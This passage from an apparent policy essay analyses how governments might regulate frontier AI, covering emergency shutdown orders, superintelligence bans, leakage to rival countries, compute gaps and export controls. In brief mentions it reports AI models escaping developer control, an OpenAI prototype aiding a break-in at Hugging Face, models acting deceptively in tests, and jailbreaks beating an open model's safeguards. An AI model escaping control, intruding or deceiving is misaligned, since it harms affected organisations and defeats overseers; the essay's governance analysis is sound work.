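| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would have received notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would have expired after 45 days. A final order would have required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasted 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding.

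Each order would have had to include its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The developer could have asked for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to a federal court in Washington. Congress would have received every order. The bill also covered a developer's internal use of a model, so an order could have applied to a prototype that nobody planned to release.

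These limits reduce arbitrary decisions more than they reduce the cost of an order. In the earlier investment example, a 45-day delay would cost the developer about $1.6 billion and turn its expected profit into a small loss. The recall of Fable in June lasted less than half as long as a provisional order could have, so the time limit alone would not have shortened it. The test for an order would have mattered more, because Lutnick would have had to claim that Fable posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. An account of a bypass that exposed minor flaws would have been weak evidence for that claim.

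The bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still have used export law by arguing that it was acting on a different ground, the diversion of technology to foreign military intelligence. A legislature that wants its limits to be effective has to decide how they apply to older powers that can have the same effect. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and court review whatever authority the government uses.

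The Kill Switch Act has broader triggers. Hugging Face's losses were far below $100 million, but the escape of OpenAI's models would probably have counted as a loss of control, so the Secretary could have acted without waiting for greater harm. Broader triggers suit a danger whose early signs are small. They also leave more to the Secretary's judgment. Many models have behaved deceptively in some test, and the Secretary would have to decide which cases were serious enough to act on.

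It also proposes requiring companies to build, in advance, the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. An order to stop does little if the developer does not know where its agents are running. Anthropic could obey the June directive quickly because customers used Fable through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. An order to the developer could not have recalled copies of an open-weight or stolen model.

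### Banning superintelligence

Unlike an emergency order, which ends when the danger does, a prohibition rests on the view that some systems are too dangerous to build at all. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law.

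The two-stage policy relies on a test small enough to be safe. If a system could escape its developer's control as soon as training finished, or even before, no such test would exist, and officials would have nothing to approve or withdraw. That possibility might lead someone to favor a ban. The case for a ban therefore depends on the claims that such a system is possible and that nobody can find out beforehand whether a particular one is safe. People who accept the first claim can still reject the second, for example because they expect tests on weaker models to show how the danger grows.

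The word "superintelligence" usually means an AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. A law that made building one a crime would need a more precise definition, so that a company could tell whether its next training run was legal. Mythos 5 already outperforms nearly every human expert at one kind of work, and a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic. The law would have to specify which tasks count, how many a system must master, and whether it must be better than an average person, the best specialist or a whole company of specialists working together.

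Even an exact definition of this kind would be hard to enforce in time, because a developer learns what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Banning precursors solves that problem by applying the ban earlier, but the earlier it applies, the more ordinary systems it covers. The ability to plan over long periods, for example, might be a step towards superintelligence, but customers also want it in agents that book travel or repair software. Reason raises this objection in its headline. Training compute would be easier to measure, but a limit on it would have the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

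In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It targets an activity instead of a level of intelligence, so officials could look for it inside a laboratory, but the boundary is still difficult to define. An engineer who asks a model to correct an error in training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company whose models design, run and judge every experiment without a person involved. A ban on the second that permitted the first would need a rule about how much of the work people must do. If the statute left that to an official's judgment, developers would have to ask permission for each new way of using their own models, and the ban would in practice become another approval system.

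## How far national rules reach when rivals are abroad

A country gains little from banning dangerous work if the work continues in another country. Economists call this leakage, mostly when discussing climate policy, where a carbon tax can lead a steelworks to move abroad. If developers in one country create 100 units of risk a year, a new rule removes 50 of them, and 30% of the removed risk reappears abroad, the rule has cut the total by 35 units, or 35%.

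Leakage can also exceed 100%. If 60% of the work that the rule stopped moved to foreign developers who took twice as much risk with it, the rule would remove 50 units of risk at home and add 60 abroad.

Frontier AI development can move abroad because a company relocates, because its customers switch to a foreign product, or because a foreign rival catches up while the company waits. None of these is likely unless the rule is very expensive to follow or delays the company a lot. Requiring a developer to secure its servers better, for example, gives a foreign rival almost no advantage.

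### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. He is much more doubtful about regulating the development of more capable models.

One problem is verifying that other countries follow the rules. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enrichment plants and special materials, which satellites and inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can at least check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that inspectors have no comparable way to check AI, because from outside the building a training run looks the same as a computer running a weather forecast, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

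National self-interest is another obstacle to international agreements. Koonin says countries keep agreements only when complying takes little sacrifice, and he cites decades of missed climate targets. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as models improved. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying but would have to take an authoritarian state's word for it.

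The last is the breadth of AI's benefits. Most countries gave up little when they decided not to build nuclear weapons, but a government that limited AI development would face opposition from oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually most patients. Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them for long.

He concludes that states can shape frontier development but cannot prevent it. He thinks the United States should require transparency from its own developers, strengthen its defences, stay at the frontier, and fund research into how models work internally. He calls a rule that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

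Koonin's claims about self-interest and benefits are political forecasts, but researchers have tested part of his claim about verification. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to count the cooling units on the roofs of a large Chinese site and estimate how much power its computers could use. One picture even showed that the fans were turning. They then used chip sales to estimate that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI sites are therefore visible, contrary to Koonin's account, though a satellite can't show what the chips are doing. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers, which is modest by frontier standards.

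### How close the rivals are

A country with a long lead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lead could be longer.

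The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases that figure on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and thinks the gap has broadly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi and Mythos did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

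Public tests may make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The difference may be because some models were trained on the public questions.

The United States has a larger advantage over China in computing power than in models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. The Horinger site that Cottier and Bye studied is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

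This shortage probably doesn't prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If one developer had all of Horinger and ran its chips at 40% of that rate, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. A chip shortage matters more for a developer's other work, such as running thousands of experiments before the main training run and serving customers after it.

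### What a delay by one country achieves

Unless foreign developers slow down too, a national rule can't postpone a dangerous capability by more than the lead that the country's own developers hold. Suppose American developers would reach the capability in January and foreign developers in July. If an American rule delays the American developers by three months, the capability first appears in April. If the rule delays them by a year, it first appears in July, at a company outside American law.

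Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. This is his main reason for wanting international coordination.

The effect of a delay also depends on which work stops. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Using its own model, the AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about leakage to other countries, but it suggests that a law regulating only one stage of development may achieve little delay.

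A delay in using new models for AI research has a much larger effect, because each generation of models helps to build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both through the AI Futures Project's model, in which the 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. They point out that this falls well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

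If these estimates are right and only American developers had to wait 60 days, the rule would use up about four months of a lead that Wang puts at six to nine. The followers might slow down too. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes how Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American ones, and a delay to the American models would also delay those answers. Nobody has measured how much the followers depend on them, so a legislature can't safely assume that this dependence would preserve the lead.

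### Who has leverage over developers

Koonin warns that an AI company that found supervision intolerable could leave the country or publish its models for anyone to use, whereas a bank is constrained by its need for a charter and access to the central bank. But there are only a few leading developers, and most are American. A company can easily move its head office, but it can't quickly move a data centre the size of Colossus 2, and the government could refuse to let it export the chips. In June, Anthropic switched off its two best models because of one letter from the Commerce Department. The United States therefore has more control over frontier AI than Koonin suggests, at least while its companies lead.

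A government can also slow foreign developers directly by restricting what they buy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Chinese companies also get around export controls. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, says $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Parekh says Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China. In November, the US government and American laboratories acted against smuggling, foreign rental and the copying of models' answers. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls of this sort, which would also hold back its competitors. The controls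 have made Huawei more important to China's AI industry, so they may become less effective if Huawei's chips improve.

The European Union has fewer leading developers but many customers. If the Commission can order a model off the European market, a developer has to weigh the profit it would lose against the cost of complying. Suppose a safety rule would cost a company $300 million a year, and the company makes an annual profit of $1.5 billion in the EU and $200 million in the United Kingdom. It would comply if the EU imposed the rule but leave the British market if Britain did.

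A company that follows European rules may follow them everywhere, because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. Legal scholars call this the Brussels Effect. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, think it more likely than a "London Effect". But restricting access to its market gives a government little control over a model that the developer doesn't plan to sell there, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

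Ritchie and colleagues warn that overly strict British rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. If British developers accounted for 4% of the world's risk, a rule that halved the risk from them would cut the total by at most 2%. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British rule on development would cover some leading research. But Google could move that work to California.

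One proposal is for the UK to have a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers, because doing nothing would leave the government few tools to protect its residents. The UK also has influence that doesn't depend on the size of its market. It held the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, and other governments and companies can use what its AI Security Institute learns from testing models, wherever the developers are based.

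### Using a short lead for defence

Even if rivals will soon have the same capability, a few months' warning can be valuable. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to a group of trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

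Zhipu's GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the American government's testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The benefit depends on how many of the flaws are fixed in time. If programmers fix 400 of the 10,000 each week, about 8,700 will be fixed when the new model arrives five months later. At 100 a week, only about 2,200 will be. A staged release that gives defenders access first can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow foreign developers, but a delay that also keeps the model from defenders wastes the lead.

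### Rules that work alone and rules that need a treaty

A duty to protect models against theft is the safest one for a country to impose alone, because theft is itself a form of leakage. Requirements for incident reports, published safety plans and audits also lose little of their effect when only one country imposes them, because complying costs a large developer too little to make it move abroad. Spending on defence helps wherever an attack comes from.

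Liability works against any company with assets a court can seize. An injured American can sue OpenAI, but would find it much harder to collect damages from a foreign laboratory that gives its model away. Requiring approval before release has a similar gap, because a government can stop a foreign company from selling access to a model but can't do much about weights that people have already downloaded. Approval is therefore most useful when the review is shorter than domestic developers' lead over foreign rivals and gives defenders time to prepare.

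Limits on the pace of development and bans on superintelligence depend most on what other countries do, because they fail if anyone else builds the system. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

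Such an agreement would need better inspection than satellites can provide. If a treaty limited each site to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, Cottier and Bye's best estimate would put Horinger within the limit, but the top of their range is 41% above it. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips. To enforce a limit on how developers use the chips, inspectors would also need to see records that companies and armies want to keep secret.

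Koonin would therefore seek agreement only on narrow uses with few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would require much less trust than a limit on development.

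Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
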